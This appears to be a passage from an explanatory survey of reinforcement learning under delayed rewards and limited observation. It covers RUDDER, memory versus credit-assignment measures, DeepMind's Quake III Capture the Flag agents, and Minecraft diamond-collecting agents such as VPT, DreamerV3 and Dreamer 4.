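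One test game in the RUDDER paper shows how much a delayed reward can slow learning, even in a tiny world. The agent moves for 20 steps on a 15-by-15 grid, but only its first two moves affect its score. The best pair of moves loses 50 points immediately and gains 150 at the end, while any other pair gains 50 points immediately. A form of Q-learning needed about 187,000 episodes on average to solve this game, and RUDDER, the paper's method, needed about 1,050.

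On Atari, Arjona-Medina and colleagues added RUDDER to PPO and trained it on 52 games for 200 million frames each. It finished ahead of ordinary PPO in 29 games and behind in 23. These are some of the final scores, averaged over three training runs:

| Game | PPO | PPO with RUDDER |
|---|---|---|
| Bowling | 56.3 | 192 |
| Solaris | 616 | 1,827 |
| Seaquest | 1,616 | 4,770 |
| Venture | 820 | 1,350 |
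| Breakout | 430 | 352 |
| Hero | 32,383 | 15,068 |
| Skiing | −29,977 | −29,978 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 0 | 0 |

Arjona-Medina and colleagues identified the first four games as ones where a high score depends on learning from delayed reward. In Bowling, the points appear only after a turn of more than 200 frames, and RUDDER moved the reward to the actions that steered the ball towards the pins. The whole lane is on the screen, so hidden information does not explain why ordinary PPO did badly. But 200 frames is just over three seconds, about a tenth of the delay in key-to-door. RUDDER made no difference in Skiing, where the delay is much longer, and it lowered the score in Hero by assigning reward to irrelevant events.

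RUDDER's LSTM also has trouble with very long episodes. According to *Episodic Return Decomposition by Difference of Implicitly Assigned Sub-Trajectory Reward* (2023), some later methods instead train a network to give every step a reward, so that the rewards add up to the episode's score. One of them estimates the score from a random sample of steps, which needs less computation but is less accurate.

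### Memory and credit assignment as separate abilities

An agent uses its memory while playing, but it needs credit assignment only while learning. Once an agent has learned to pick up every key, it can keep doing so without representing what keys are for. Conversely, an agent may have a perfect record of an episode and still be unable to identify which event earned the reward.

Ni, Eysenbach and colleagues (2023), in *When Do Transformers Shine in RL?*, gave each ability a measure. The memory length of a task is the number of recent observations an agent needs to predict the next observation and reward as well as it could from the full history. They proved that the best policy never has to look back further than this, and it may need less. The credit assignment length is the number of steps it takes for the best action to pull ahead of every other action in total reward, in the worst case.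 They estimated by hand what existing tasks require:

| Task | Steps | Memory the best policy needs | Credit assignment length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passive visual match | 600 | whole episode | at most 18 steps |
| Active visual match | 600 | whole episode | whole episode |
| Key-to-door, 2D version | 530 | short | whole episode |
| Numpad | 500 | long | short |
| Catch, with all reward at the end | 280 | one step | whole episode |

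They then built two T-mazes that differ by a single step. In the passive version, the agent starts on the cue and immediately receives a small penalty for any step that does not take it towards the junction. It has to remember the cue for the whole episode, but its credit assignment length is 1. In the active version, the cue is one step to the left of the start. Going to look at it earns nothing until the end, so the credit assignment length is the whole episode.

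In the passive maze, transformer agents solved every length up to 1,500 steps, while LSTM agents began to fail at 250. In the active maze, both kinds of agent failed at 250 steps, though transformers did better than LSTMs at around 100. A second layer helped at these medium lengths but not at long ones, and four layers were no better than two.

The active maze does not completely isolate credit assignment. Looking at the cue helps only if the agent already knows how to use it, and an agent that seldom looks gets little practice. Key-to-door avoids this problem because an agent with the key needs no memory to open the door. Both kinds of agent also struggled on key-to-door at 250 steps, which supports Ni and colleagues' conclusion that transformers improve memory much more than long-term credit assignment.

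The figure of 1,500 steps also depends on how simple the T-maze is. Ni and colleagues tested a 2D version of passive visual match, in which the agent sees only the cells around it. Over long delays, transformer agents chose the right colour only about a third of the time, close to what an agent without memory could achieve. The apples may be the cause here too, since the reward for the right colour becomes a smaller part of the total as the episode gets longer. Ni and colleagues acknowledge that credit assignment length does not account for such unrelated rewards.

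In first-person games, partial observability tends to create both a memory problem and a credit assignment problem over the same delay, because the agent has to act to get information. If it needs to know the colour of a square, for example, it has to learn that looking at the square was worthwhile, although looking earned no reward at the time, and it has to remember the colour until it is useful.

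### Work from 2025 and 2026

Some agents can now remember information for far more than 1,500 steps. *ELMUR* (2025) adds an external memory to each layer of a transformer that processes only ten steps at a time. After training on sequences of three such segments, it always solved T-mazes with corridors of up to a million steps, which is more than 18 hours of play at 15 decisions a second. But these mazes test whether an agent can retain a cue, so the result is little evidence of whether it could learn to look for one.

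Transformers are not always the better choice, however. *ALER* (2026) compares several agents on the Endless T-Maze, where each new cue replaces the last. When the maze had five corridors of two to five steps each, an LSTM agent succeeded in 100% of episodes and the gated transformer GTrXL in 4%. *Memory Retention Is Not Enough to Master Memory Tasks in Reinforcement Learning* suggests that GTrXL is unstable when rewards are sparse, since it did well on a different memory task that gave regular rewards and penalties. A good memory may therefore help little if the agent gets too little reward to learn how to use it.

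Recent credit assignment methods often estimate what would have happened if the agent had acted differently. *Look Back* (2026) trains a world model to estimate this and tests it on a simplified key-to-door task, with random rewards between the key and the door. The model reduced how much the agent had to play to learn the connection between the key and the door. *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* (2026) measures how much each action contributes compared with what a chosen baseline policy would have done. In a five-by-five grid, picking up a key earned about as much credit as opening the door five steps later. Neither test uses first-person images, and the five-step gap is far shorter than the 450 steps in Hung and colleagues' tasks.

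Researchers now also apply these ideas to language-model agents, which may take many turns before learning whether they succeeded. *Learning What to Remember* (2026) cites value transport as an earlier approach to long delays, and its own method estimates how much each rewrite of an agent's memory contributed to the result. *AgentOPSD* (2026) notes that methods like RUDDER require an additional trained model or many extra trial runs. It instead estimates each turn's credit with a single extra pass through a teacher model.

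## Capture the Flag in Quake III

Capture the Flag combines most of the obstacles described so far. Players see the game in first person, much of what matters happens out of view, and the result comes after five minutes and thousands of actions. In *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning*, Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2018) trained agents using only the screen image and game points, and these agents beat experienced human players. The game runs on DeepMind Lab, as do the laser tag tasks on which some of IMPALA's agents had scored about zero.

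### Rules and maps

Each team has a base with a flag. To score, a player touches the flag in the opposing base, carries it home and touches the team's own flag, which must be at its base. Players can tag opponents with a gadget. A tagged player drops any flag and reappears at the home base after a delay. A dropped flag returns to its base at once if a player from its own team touches it, but an opponent who touches it picks it up. The team that has scored more often after five minutes wins.

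The agent receives an 84-by-84-pixel image covering 90 degrees of its surroundings 15 times a second. The screen also shows the agent's team, shield and flag status. It does not show the rest of the map, players who are out of view, or what the agent's teammate sees. Teammates cannot communicate outside the game.

The map changes from game to game. For indoor maps, a program places rooms on a grid of 13 by 13 or 17 by 17 cells, connects them with a maze of corridors and removes the dead ends. It then replaces one half of the map with a rotated copy of the other, so that neither team has an advantage. The bases are red and blue, the corridors yellow and the other rooms grey, so a single image shows whether the agent is in a base, a corridor or another room, but not which corridor it is in. The program also rotates the whole map at random so that the agents can't use the sky to tell direction.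 The 1,000 outdoor maps are hilly landscapes with rocks and cacti, and Jaderberg and colleagues kept ten of these maps for testing.

### Teammates and opponents of similar skill

An agent needs other players to learn from. Jaderberg and colleagues thought that training one only against copies of itself was unstable, so they trained 30 agents at once in two-against-two games. Each agent had its own network and learned only from its own experience.

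A game teaches little if the result is certain beforehand. The system therefore gave every agent an Elo rating, a measure of skill borrowed from chess, and matched agents with similar ratings. The chance that one team beats another is

P = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

where d is the first team's total rating minus the second team's. To set up a game, the system picked one agent at random and then chose three more. The probability of choosing a candidate was proportional to

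exp(−(p − 0.5)² / (2σ²)), with σ = 1/6

where p is the first agent's estimated chance of beating the candidate. A candidate that the first agent would beat 90% of the time was about 18 times less likely to join the game than an equally skilled one. The system then divided the four agents into teams at random, so they also had to learn to play with unfamiliar teammates.

### Evolving the rewards

A game lasts 4,500 steps, and only the final result counts. The agents' discount factor was 0.99, which halves a reward's value for every 69 steps (less than five seconds) of delay. At the start of a game, a reward for winning would be worth only about 2 × 10⁻²⁰ of its full value.

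Jaderberg and colleagues therefore rewarded the agents for 13 kinds of event, which the game reports through its points. Each agent had its own reward for each event. The table groups the events and compares the signs of these internal rewards with Quake's standard points:

| Event | Sign of internal reward | Quake points |
|---|---|---|
| Agent captures the flag | + | 6 |
| Teammate captures the flag | + | 5 |
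| Agent tags an opponent who has the flag | + | 2 |
| Agent tags an opponent who does not have the flag | + | 1 |
| Agent picks up or returns a flag | + | 1 each |
| Teammate picks up or returns a flag | + | 0 |
| Agent is tagged, with or without the flag | − | 0 |
| Opponents capture, pick up or return a flag | − | 0 |

The sizes of the internal rewards started at random and then evolved:

1. From time to time, the system compared an agent with another from the population and used their ratings to estimate which would win.
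2. If the estimated chance of winning was below 70%, the losing agent copied the better one's network, internal rewards and training settings.
3. Each copied reward or setting then had a 5% chance of changing, in most cases by 20% up or down.
4. The agent played at least 1,000 games before it could change again.

Reinforcement learning trained each agent to collect its internal rewards, while a slower process favoured rewards that led to wins. Early in training, the agents had a large reward for picking up the opponents' flag. Later that reward shrank, while the reward for tagging opponents and the penalty when the opponents captured a flag both doubled. Quake's standard points include no such penalty. The agents also began to defend their base more often as training went on.

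The agents' networks learned from all 13 kinds of event. *Capture the Flag* (Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2019) describes the agents as learning from a single signal per match, whether their team won, but that is true only of the slower process, evolution. Evolution adjusted how much each event mattered, but the researchers chose whether its reward was positive or negative, and a change of 20% cannot reverse that.

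### A memory with two speeds

The agent has to react to an opponent within a fraction of a second and also carry out much longer plans, such as fetching a flag. Its network therefore contains two LSTMs, a fast one that updates at every step and a slow one that updates once every 5 to 20 steps (0.3 to 1.3 seconds). The evolutionary process tunes the slow LSTM's interval.

At each update, the slow LSTM produces a forecast for the steps until its next one. The forecast is a probability distribution over a list of numbers that summarises the situation. The fast LSTM combines it with each new image to produce its own distribution, and the agent chooses its action from a sample of that. Leaving out some smaller terms, training maximises

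expected return − β × D(fast, slow)

where D measures how far the fast distribution departs from the slow one and β sets how much this counts. The fast LSTM therefore has an incentive to follow the forecast unless a new image gives it good reason to depart from it. This makes the agent's actions more consistent over time and encourages it to use its memory.

The two LSTMs also share an external memory that stores information in separate slots. Jaderberg and colleagues called the complete agent FTW, short for "For The Win".

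### What each part contributed

Each agent trained for two billion steps, which is about 450,000 games or a little over four years of continuous play. The population of 30 agents gathered about 128 years of experience in total, with 1,920 games running in parallel. According to the 2019 results, the agents reached the level of average human players after about 100,000 games, or nearly a year of play, and passed strong players after about 180,000 games.

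Jaderberg and colleagues also trained simpler agents. One had a single LSTM, played only with and against copies of itself, and was rewarded only for the final result. It played hardly better than random. An otherwise identical agent that learned from Quake's standard points rose to just below the level of strong human players. Both agents had the same view and maps, so the first obstacle to learning was the lack of useful reward. The low discount factor may exaggerate this result, since it gives the final reward almost no weight for most of the match.

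To test navigation and teamwork without any fighting, Jaderberg and colleagues removed the opponents and counted the flags that two copies of each agent captured per match. The agents had not trained on this version of the game, and the maps were new to them:

| Players | Flags per match |
|---|---|
| Scripted bots | 14 |
| Single LSTM, self-play, Quake points | 9 |
| Single LSTM, population, Quake points | 14 |
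| Single LSTM, population, evolved rewards | 23 |
| Complete FTW agent | 37 |

The largest increase, from 23 to 37, came from replacing the single LSTM with the two-speed network and its external memory. When Jaderberg and colleagues trained agents specifically for this version, the same change raised the score from 30 to 44. Better memory therefore helped even when rewards were frequent and there was no enemy to track. The scripted bots could access the whole map and full game state but scored much lower than FTW, so a player's performance depends on more than how much information is hidden.

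### Matches against people

Forty people with experience of first-person games took part in the main tournament, on indoor maps that neither they nor the agents had seen before. Each person played two practice games against scripted bots, then seven games with randomly chosen teammates and opponents. They did not know which players were agents and could not talk to each other. Jaderberg and colleagues classed the best 20% as strong players and the rest as average.

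Synced's *DeepMind AI Reaches Human-Level Performance in Quake III Arena* (2019) reports Elo ratings of 1600 for the agents, 1300 for strong players and 1050 for average ones. According to the formula above, two agents would beat two strong players about 97% of the time. In the tournament, no all-human team beat a team of two FTW agents, and human pairs captured 16 fewer flags per game on average. A person paired with an agent beat two agents in 5% of games. Participants surveyed rated the agents as more collaborative than the human players.

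PC Gamer's *Quake 3 bots play 450,000 games of Capture the Flag* gives much closer win probabilities of 74% for the agents, 52% for strong players and 43% for average ones. These appear to be averages over a mix of teammates and opponents, so they don't measure how often agents beat people.

The participants had only ten minutes of practice with this version of the game, and the strong group had eight people. In a separate study, two professional games testers played as a team against a fixed pair of agents and could talk to each other. After twelve hours of practice, they won only 25% of games on randomly generated maps and drew 6.3%.

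The human players did much better on a single complex map that stayed the same. After six hours of play, or about 70 matches, they could beat the agents consistently. They had drawn their own maps, worked out which routes the agents preferred, and coordinated their captures to avoid those routes. According to IEEE Spectrum, this result appeared in a supplement, not in the *Science* article itself. The agents' advantage therefore depended partly on maps that changed before people could study them. People also needed far less play than the agents to learn this game, though they brought years of experience from elsewhere.

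### Slower and less accurate agents

The agents had faster reactions and better aim than the people they played. They tried to tag a newly visible opponent after 258 milliseconds on average, compared with 559 for people. They succeeded in 80% of their attempts, compared with 48% for people. People were better at long range, helped by a sharper image and finer controls. They made 17% of their tags from more than five map units away, while the agents made only 0.5% of theirs from that distance.

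Jaderberg and colleagues tested the effect of aim by cancelling some of the agents' tags at random, without retraining the agents. Against a team of mid-level scripted bots, the agents won almost every game at their normal accuracy and about 90% of games when their accuracy was reduced to 40%. With accuracy similar to a person's, they still won more often than people did, but their average lead in flags was about the same as people's. Good aim therefore seems to explain much of the margin by which the agents normally won.

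Slowing the agents' successful tags in the same way did not change their win rate against the bots up to an average of 375 milliseconds. At 448 milliseconds, the win rate fell to 85%. People took 627 milliseconds on average, so the test did not slow the agents to human speed.

For the 2019 version, Jaderberg and colleagues trained new agents that received every image 267 milliseconds late. If they otherwise reacted as fast as the original agents, their response time would be about 525 milliseconds, close to the human average. People still won few games against them:

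| Human players | Games won against delayed agents |
|---|---|
| Professional testers | 30% |
| Strong players | 21% |
| Average players | 12% |

The delayed agents tagged opponents about as often as people did but captured, picked up and recovered more flags. This is better evidence than the earlier tests that the agents' advantage went beyond reflexes, because the agents had trained with the delay and played against people.

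### Reading game facts from the agent's memory

To find out what the agents had learned about the game, Jaderberg and colleagues wrote 40 yes-or-no questions, such as whether the agent had the flag or had recently seen its teammate. They asked each question about the present and about four moments shortly before or after it, which made 200 questions in total. For each one, they trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to predict the answer from the current contents of the two LSTMs. The agents were never explicitly trained to represent these facts, but a successful probe shows that the LSTMs contained the information.

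Each probe's score is how often it ranked a random moment when the answer was yes above a random moment when it was no, so guessing gives 50%. When the question was whether both flags were lying away from their bases, the probe scored 91% on the FTW agent and 70% on the self-play agent trained on Quake's points.

Some facts could be read from a single artificial neuron. One became active when the opponents had taken the agent's flag, and another when the agent's teammate was carrying the opponents' flag. After 45,000 games, this information was spread over many neurons, and by about 200,000 games a single neuron represented it. Jaderberg and colleagues required such a neuron to be correct at more than 97% of steps. That is a weak test for rare events, since a neuron that never became active would also pass if the event occurred at fewer than 3% of steps.

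These results are weaker evidence of memory than they may seem. When the camera does not show that an opponent has taken the flag, the agent can still tell from the flag status displayed on the screen or from its latest internal reward, an input to the network that changes when opponents pick up the flag anywhere on the map. One neuron that responded to an opponent carrying the flag was at first most sensitive to the part of the image showing the carrier, and then to the on-screen display after the flag had returned to base. The probes also covered only the previous 20 frames, which is little more than a second even if each frame is a full step.

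The external memory provides better evidence, because the screen never shows the layout of a new map. Early in a match, the agent mainly retrieved memories of its own recent path. Once it had found both bases, it mainly retrieved memories formed at their entrances, which would help it plan a route between them. Only agents with the two-speed memory learned to wait in the opponents' base for the flag to reappear.

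### Full first-person shooters

The agents played a simplified game, with a single gadget, colour-coded indoor maps and 540 possible combinations of actions. In 2019, Jaderberg and colleagues reported early results from the full version of Quake III, which has professionally designed maps, more game modes and more equipment. Agents playing this version were beginning to challenge the researchers in test matches, but the report gives no ratings or win rates.

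No later published test appears to show agents trained by reinforcement learning from pixels reaching human level in a full modern shooter. The Doom agents of 2020 beat every scripted bot but remained below expert players. Newer games are also much slower to simulate. Pearce and Zhu (2021), in *Counter-Strike Deathmatch with Large-Scale Behavioural Cloning*, reported that Counter-Strike: Global Offensive runs at about 200 frames a second on a modern graphics card, compared with 7,000 for Doom on one processor core. At that speed, a single card would need about 116 days to produce the two billion images that one FTW agent trained on, and more than nine years for all 30 agents. Pearce and Zhu therefore trained their agent on recorded human play, and it matched a casual player but not a strong one.

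Later projects have also avoided learning a modern shooter from scratch. *Learning to Move Like Professional Counter-Strike Players* (Durst, Xie and colleagues, 2024) uses recorded matches as well, while *Agents Play Thousands of 3D Video Games* (2025) builds its players around behaviour trees, which are structured sets of rules. Reinforcement learning research still often uses older games. For example, *Enhancing Reinforcement Learning in 3D Environments through Semantic Segmentation* (2025) tests its method in ViZDoom.

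## Collecting a diamond in Minecraft from the screen

Since 2019, researchers have used a Minecraft task as a standard test, in which an agent starts with nothing in a new world and must obtain a diamond. Experienced players need about 20 minutes, or 24,000 actions at 20 a second. An untrained agent may never get past the first step, whereas an untrained agent in Capture the Flag could by chance trigger some of the 13 kinds of event that earned rewards.

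### A long chain that ends underground

The usual route passes through 12 items:

1. Chop down part of a tree for logs, then turn logs into planks and planks into sticks.
2. Build a crafting table from planks and use it to make a wooden pickaxe.
3. Mine cobblestone with the wooden pickaxe and make a stone pickaxe.
4. Mine iron ore with the stone pickaxe, build a furnace from cobblestone, and smelt the ore into iron ingots.
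5. Make an iron pickaxe from ingots and sticks.
6. Dig down, find diamond ore and mine it with the iron pickaxe.

Some steps need several of the same item. A furnace takes eight pieces of cobblestone, for example, and an iron pickaxe takes three ingots.

The game generates a new world for every attempt, so an agent cannot memorise a route. Diamond ore lies deep underground, near lava and monsters. Nothing on the surface shows where the ore is, so the agent has to dig to find it.

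The first step is already out of reach for random play. Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022), in *Video PreTraining (VPT)*, consider an agent that is already facing a tree. It must hold down the attack button for 60 steps, or three seconds, to get one log. If it presses the button with probability ½ at each step, its chance of doing so 60 times in a row is

(½)^60 ≈ 9 × 10⁻¹⁹

This would take it about 2.3 × 10¹⁸ steps on average, or 3.7 billion years of play, even if it never looked away from the tree.

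*Mastering diverse control tasks through world models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2025) gives a far smaller chance, about 10⁻⁵⁶⁰. It assumes that the agent chooses among 25 actions and has to repeat the right one 400 times. With 60 repetitions, the chance would still be about 10⁻⁸⁴.

Hidden information does not cause this difficulty, since the tree is right in front of the agent. The screen even shows cracks spreading across the block, but like the red light in the combination lock, they do not help an agent that acts at random.

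### The MineRL competitions

*The MineRL 2019 Competition on Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning using Human Priors* (Guss, Codel and Hofmann, 2019) proposed a contest to find methods that learn the diamond task from little practice. The contest supplied recordings of human play with over 60 million pairs of game states and actions. The proposal for the second contest, *The MineRL 2020 Competition on Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning using Human Priors* (2021), names sparse rewards and long time horizons as the two crucial challenges.

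The agent received a first-person image of 64 by 64 pixels and a list of the relevant items it was carrying. It could craft an item with a single action instead of navigating menus. It earned a reward the first time it obtained each item in an episode. In the 2021 version, these rewards rose from 1 point for a log to 256 for an iron pickaxe and 1,024 for a diamond. An agent that made a stone pickaxe and a furnace in every episode but never found iron would average 99 points, while one that always made an iron pickaxe but never found a diamond would average 547.

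Milani, Topin and colleagues (2020) describe the rules of the first contest in *Retrospective Analysis of the 2019 MineRL Competition on Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning*. Finalists submitted a training program instead of a trained agent. The organisers ran each program from random weights for up to six days and 8 million frames, about 110 hours of play. They also changed the game's textures and altered the actions so a program written around particular details of the game would fail. Entrants could not write rules such as switching to a new policy after collecting a certain number of logs.

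These are the best average scores over 100 episodes, from Milani and colleagues and from Kanervisto, Milani and colleagues (2022), in *MineRL Diamond 2021 Competition*:

| Contest | Frames of practice allowed | Best score | Diamonds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 8 million | 61.61 | 0 |
| 2020 | 8 million | 39.55 | 0 |
| 2021, research track | 8 million | 76.97 | 0 |
| 2021, introductory track | no limit | 645.55 | 21 |

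The original winner in 2020 had scored over 70, but the organisers later disqualified it for breaking the rules.

No entrant obtained a diamond in the first two years. In 2019, the best team came within one or two items of a diamond in at least one episode. Its agent learned from both human recordings and its own play. The second-place team scored 42.41 by learning from the recordings alone. The ninth-placed team used PPO without human data and scored 7.87, about what an agent earns for logs, planks and sticks. Human recordings therefore helped much more than trial and error when practice was limited to 110 hours.

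Agents first collected diamonds in 2021, in a new contest track that allowed hand-written rules and unlimited training. The winning team, WinOrGoHome, trained an agent with PPO on 2.5 billion frames, about 300 times the limit in the other track. It designed 20 useful actions, blocked some when they would be pointless, and gave more detailed rewards than the contest did. The runner-up wrote rules for everything except chopping trees, which its agent learned. That agent made an iron pickaxe in 70% of episodes and found a diamond in 10%.

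WinOrGoHome's agent had hardly any visual memory. Its network followed IMPALA's design but left out the LSTM, and it received four frames that together covered less than a second. It also received counts of the items it was carrying and of those it had collected, which showed its progress along the chain. An agent can evidently find a diamond in a fifth of episodes without remembering the terrain it has crossed, although a better memory might have raised that rate.

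### Learning from videos without recorded actions

People have posted a huge amount of Minecraft video online, but a video does not record which keys the player pressed. Baker and colleagues, at OpenAI, filled in the missing actions and then trained an agent to imitate them:

1. They paid contractors to play while a program recorded the screen, keys and mouse.
2. They trained a network on 1,962 hours of these recordings to infer the action at each frame. This inverse dynamics model receives the frames before and after the action, and it identified 90.6% of key presses correctly.
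3. They found about 270,000 hours of video online and kept about 70,000, leaving out parts with, for example, a picture of the player's face on the screen. The inverse dynamics model then labelled these videos with actions.
4. They trained a policy to predict each action from the current and earlier frames, a method called behavioural cloning. This took nine days on 720 graphics cards.

Inferring a past action is much easier than predicting the next one. If a block is whole in one frame and gone a few frames later, the player was probably attacking it. To predict that the player is about to attack it, a network has to work out what the player intends. The inverse model needed about a hundredth as much data as a policy trained on the same recordings, and 100 hours would have been enough for most of its benefit.

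The agent used the mouse and keyboard as a person does, crafting by dragging items into place. After training by imitation alone, it could chop trees and occasionally build a crafting table, but it averaged only 0.19 tables an hour, compared with 5.44 for the human contractors.

Baker and colleagues then trained it with reinforcement learning, giving rewards for each item on the way to a diamond pickaxe. Training ran for about 1.3 million episodes of up to ten minutes, or 14 billion frames. They compared different starting points:

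| Training before reinforcement learning | Result after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|
| None | Sometimes got sticks by breaking leaves, but never learned to collect logs reliably |
| Imitation of all the videos | Mined iron ore and built furnaces, but never learned to smelt iron |
| Imitation of all the videos, then of early-game videos | Found diamonds in almost 20% of episodes and made a diamond pickaxe in 2.5% |

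All three agents had the same first-person view, kind of world and rewards. The agent that started untrained failed because it almost never obtained the first item, so it could not learn from the rewards for later ones. Imitation made the early items common enough for reinforcement learning to work on the later ones.

Reinforcement learning can also erase skills the agent learned by imitation before they become useful. An agent that has just learned to chop trees gets no reward yet for knowing how to make a pickaxe, so it can forget how. Baker and colleagues therefore penalised the agent for moving too far from the policy it had learned by imitation. Without this penalty, even the agent trained on early-game videos did not progress beyond logs, planks, sticks and crafting tables.

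The best agent compares well with people, who played under the same ten-minute limit:

| Item | Agent | Proficient players |
|---|---|---|
| Iron pickaxe | over 80% | 57% |
| Diamond | almost 20% | 15% |
| Diamond pickaxe | 2.5% | 12% |

The agent found a first diamond at least as often as people did. It was much worse at making a diamond pickaxe, which takes three diamonds and another round of crafting.

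### DreamerV3: practising inside a learned model

DreamerV3, the agent that did well on both Atari-57 and DMLab-30, learned to find diamonds without any human recordings. It uses a world model with a recurrent memory, h, and a compressed description of the current image, z. At each step, the model does the following:

1. It updates its memory from the previous memory, description and action: h(t) = f(h(t−1), z(t−1), a(t−1)).
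2. It predicts the new description from memory alone, before receiving the new image.
3. It computes the actual description, z(t), from its memory and the new image.
4. It uses h(t) and z(t) to predict the reward and whether the episode will continue, and to reconstruct the image.

The first three steps resemble the belief update in a POMDP, but the model learns whatever memory helps it reconstruct images and predict rewards.

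Training reduces the errors in step 4 and the difference between the predicted description in step 2 and the actual one in step 3. Once the predictions are good enough, the agent can practise without the game. It starts from a situation it has experienced, and the actor chooses an action. The world model then predicts the next description and reward, and uses the predicted description in place of one computed from an image. This repeats for 15 time steps.

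At 20 steps a second, 15 steps last less than a second, so the agent never imagines a whole trip to a diamond. The critic estimates the reward that would follow the imagined sequence, so later rewards can influence earlier actions over many rounds of practice. But DreamerV3's discount factor of 0.997 would reduce a reward 20 minutes away to about 5 × 10⁻³² of its value, so the agent depends on rewards for the items it obtains along the way.

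The world model also helps when rewards are sparse because it learns from every image. Across 14 tasks, Hafner and colleagues found that DreamerV3's performance depended mostly on learning to reconstruct its inputs, and less on learning to predict rewards and values. Enemy labels gave Arnold, the Doom agent, similarly frequent feedback, but DreamerV3 needs no labels.

DreamerV3 explores using the same kind of bonus for randomness as A3C, with no reward for novelty. It scales down large returns before training but not small ones, so the bonus has more influence when rewards are rare.

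Randomness alone would not have been enough for the ordinary game, as the odds of getting a log show. Hafner and colleagues changed the game and its controls in several ways:

- Blocks broke within a few steps, so the agent did not have to hold a button for hundreds of steps.
- The agent chose from 25 actions, including single actions for crafting items.
- It earned 1 point the first time it obtained each of the 12 items in an episode, plus or minus 0.01 for each heart of health it gained or lost.
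- It received a complete count of the items it was carrying, and the largest number of each it had held so far in the episode.

The agent still had to navigate using images of 64 by 64 pixels. Hafner and colleagues ran training ten times, with 100 million steps per run. Each run covered about 1,400 hours of play and took nine days on one graphics card. The agent found at least one diamond in every run.

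However, a training run can find a diamond even if the agent rarely succeeds. A run of 100 million steps fits about 2,800 full 30-minute episodes, and more if the agent sometimes dies early. Hafner and colleagues reported in the 2023 preprint that, by the end of training, DreamerV3 found a diamond in only 0.4% of episodes. Its average return was 9.1, compared with 7.1 for IMPALA, 6.3 for Rainbow (an improved DQN) and 5.1 for PPO. Some of the other agents reached the iron pickaxe, but none of them found a diamond.

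WinOrGoHome's agent found diamonds in 2021, and Kanervisto and colleagues mention no human recordings in its training. Hafner and colleagues describe DreamerV3, which came later, as the first algorithm to collect diamonds from scratch without human data or a curriculum. WinOrGoHome's agent found them far more often than DreamerV3, but the team had designed its rewards and actions around the game, and it trained on 25 times as many frames. DreamerV3 used the same learning settings as for Atari, although it also needed a modified game.

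### Dreamer 4: learning without playing

Dreamer 4 does not play the game at all during training. Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, trained it on 2,541 hours of recordings from OpenAI's contractors, including their keys and mouse movements. Training had three stages:

1. A transformer learned to predict the next frame from recent frames and actions. It generates each frame by starting from random noise and refining it in four rounds.
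2. The same network learned to imitate the contractors' actions and predict rewards for 20 small tasks, such as mining iron ore or making a stone pickaxe.
3. The agent practised these tasks inside the world model, starting from situations in the recordings. As in Video PreTraining, it was penalised for moving too far from its imitation policy.

A person can also play inside the model with a mouse and keyboard. In a test with 16 tasks, such as building a wall or riding a boat, the person completed 14. The best earlier Minecraft model allowed only five of the tasks to be completed, partly because it added large structures the player had never built.

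Dreamer 4's model can use only the last 9.6 seconds of play, though. If a player turns away from a house for longer than that, the model has no record of what the house looked like. Because the agent practises inside this model, it gets no reliable benefit from remembering a place for a minute. Items in the inventory also sometimes change without reason.

For the diamond test, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap put Dreamer 4 in the real game for 1,000 episodes of 60 minutes. It used an ordinary mouse and keyboard, with normal block breaking and crafting menus. They also gave it a fixed list of 25 tasks to work through, from collecting ten logs to mining diamonds. Here are the percentages of episodes in which different agents obtained four of the items:

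| Agent | Log | Stone pickaxe | Iron pickaxe | Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video PreTraining, imitation only | 84.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Imitation of contractors, no task list | 71.4 | 8.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Imitation of contractors, with task list | 97.3 | 53.8 | 0.6 | 0.0 |
| Imitation using the world model, no task list | 92.6 | 38.4 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Imitation using the world model, with task list | 99.6 | 89.4 | 16.9 | 0.0 |
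| Dreamer 4, with practice in the world model | 99.1 | 90.1 | 29.0 | 0.7 |

Dreamer 4 got a log in 99.1% of episodes, even though each episode took place in a new world and the agent had never played. The enormous number of possible worlds was no great obstacle to this first step because trees look much alike across worlds, so the agent could apply what it had learned from the recordings.

Much of the later success came from the task list, which raised the rate for iron pickaxes from 0.1% to 16.9% when the agent used the world model to imitate people. Without the list, an agent has to work out what to do next from recent frames. The list also makes the agent build a new crafting table for each of the three pickaxes, so it doesn't have to find its way back to an old one. Practice inside the world model then raised the iron pickaxe rate to 29.0% and produced the only diamonds, in seven of the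 1,000 episodes.

### How Dreamer 4 compares with Video PreTraining

Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap report that Dreamer 4 did much better than Video PreTraining with a hundredth of the data. That fraction is based on the 270,000 hours of video that Baker and colleagues found, but they trained on only about 70,000 of those hours, 28 times as much as Dreamer 4 used. The performance comparison is also uneven, because Video PreTraining learned from inferred actions, while Dreamer 4 had the contractors' real ones.

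The performance comparison covers only the version of Video PreTraining that learned by imitation, which is the fair choice for a test without practice in the game. Baker and colleagues also trained an imitation agent further on recordings of contractors building houses, and that agent made stone tools, unlike the one in the table.

With reinforcement learning, the Video PreTraining agent found diamonds in almost 20% of ten-minute episodes, after about 194,000 hours of practice in the game. Dreamer 4 found them in 0.7% of 60-minute episodes, but it needed no practice in the game.

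Dreamer 4 might also work with fewer recorded actions. In a separate test, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap trained the world model on all 2,541 hours of video but included the actions for only 100 hours. The model got 85% of the benefit of having all the actions on one measure of image accuracy, and all of it on another. This test measured the model's predictions, not the agent's success at finding diamonds.

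### Language models as planners

*Decoupling Planning and Control for Instructable Agents* (Tang, Allen and colleagues, 2026) gets the plan from a general-purpose language model that can read images, instead of from a fixed list. The model occasionally writes instructions, and a controller based on DreamerV3 turns them into actions at the speed of the game. To teach the controller to follow instructions, another model describes parts of the controller's past play in words, and the controller learns to repeat that play when given the description.

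Tang and colleagues tested the system in seven environments, including the MineRL diamond task. In all seven, the language model GPT-4o did better when it gave instructions to the controller than when it chose each action itself. Knowing the recipe for an iron pickaxe is therefore not enough, because an agent must also turn it into a long series of movements.

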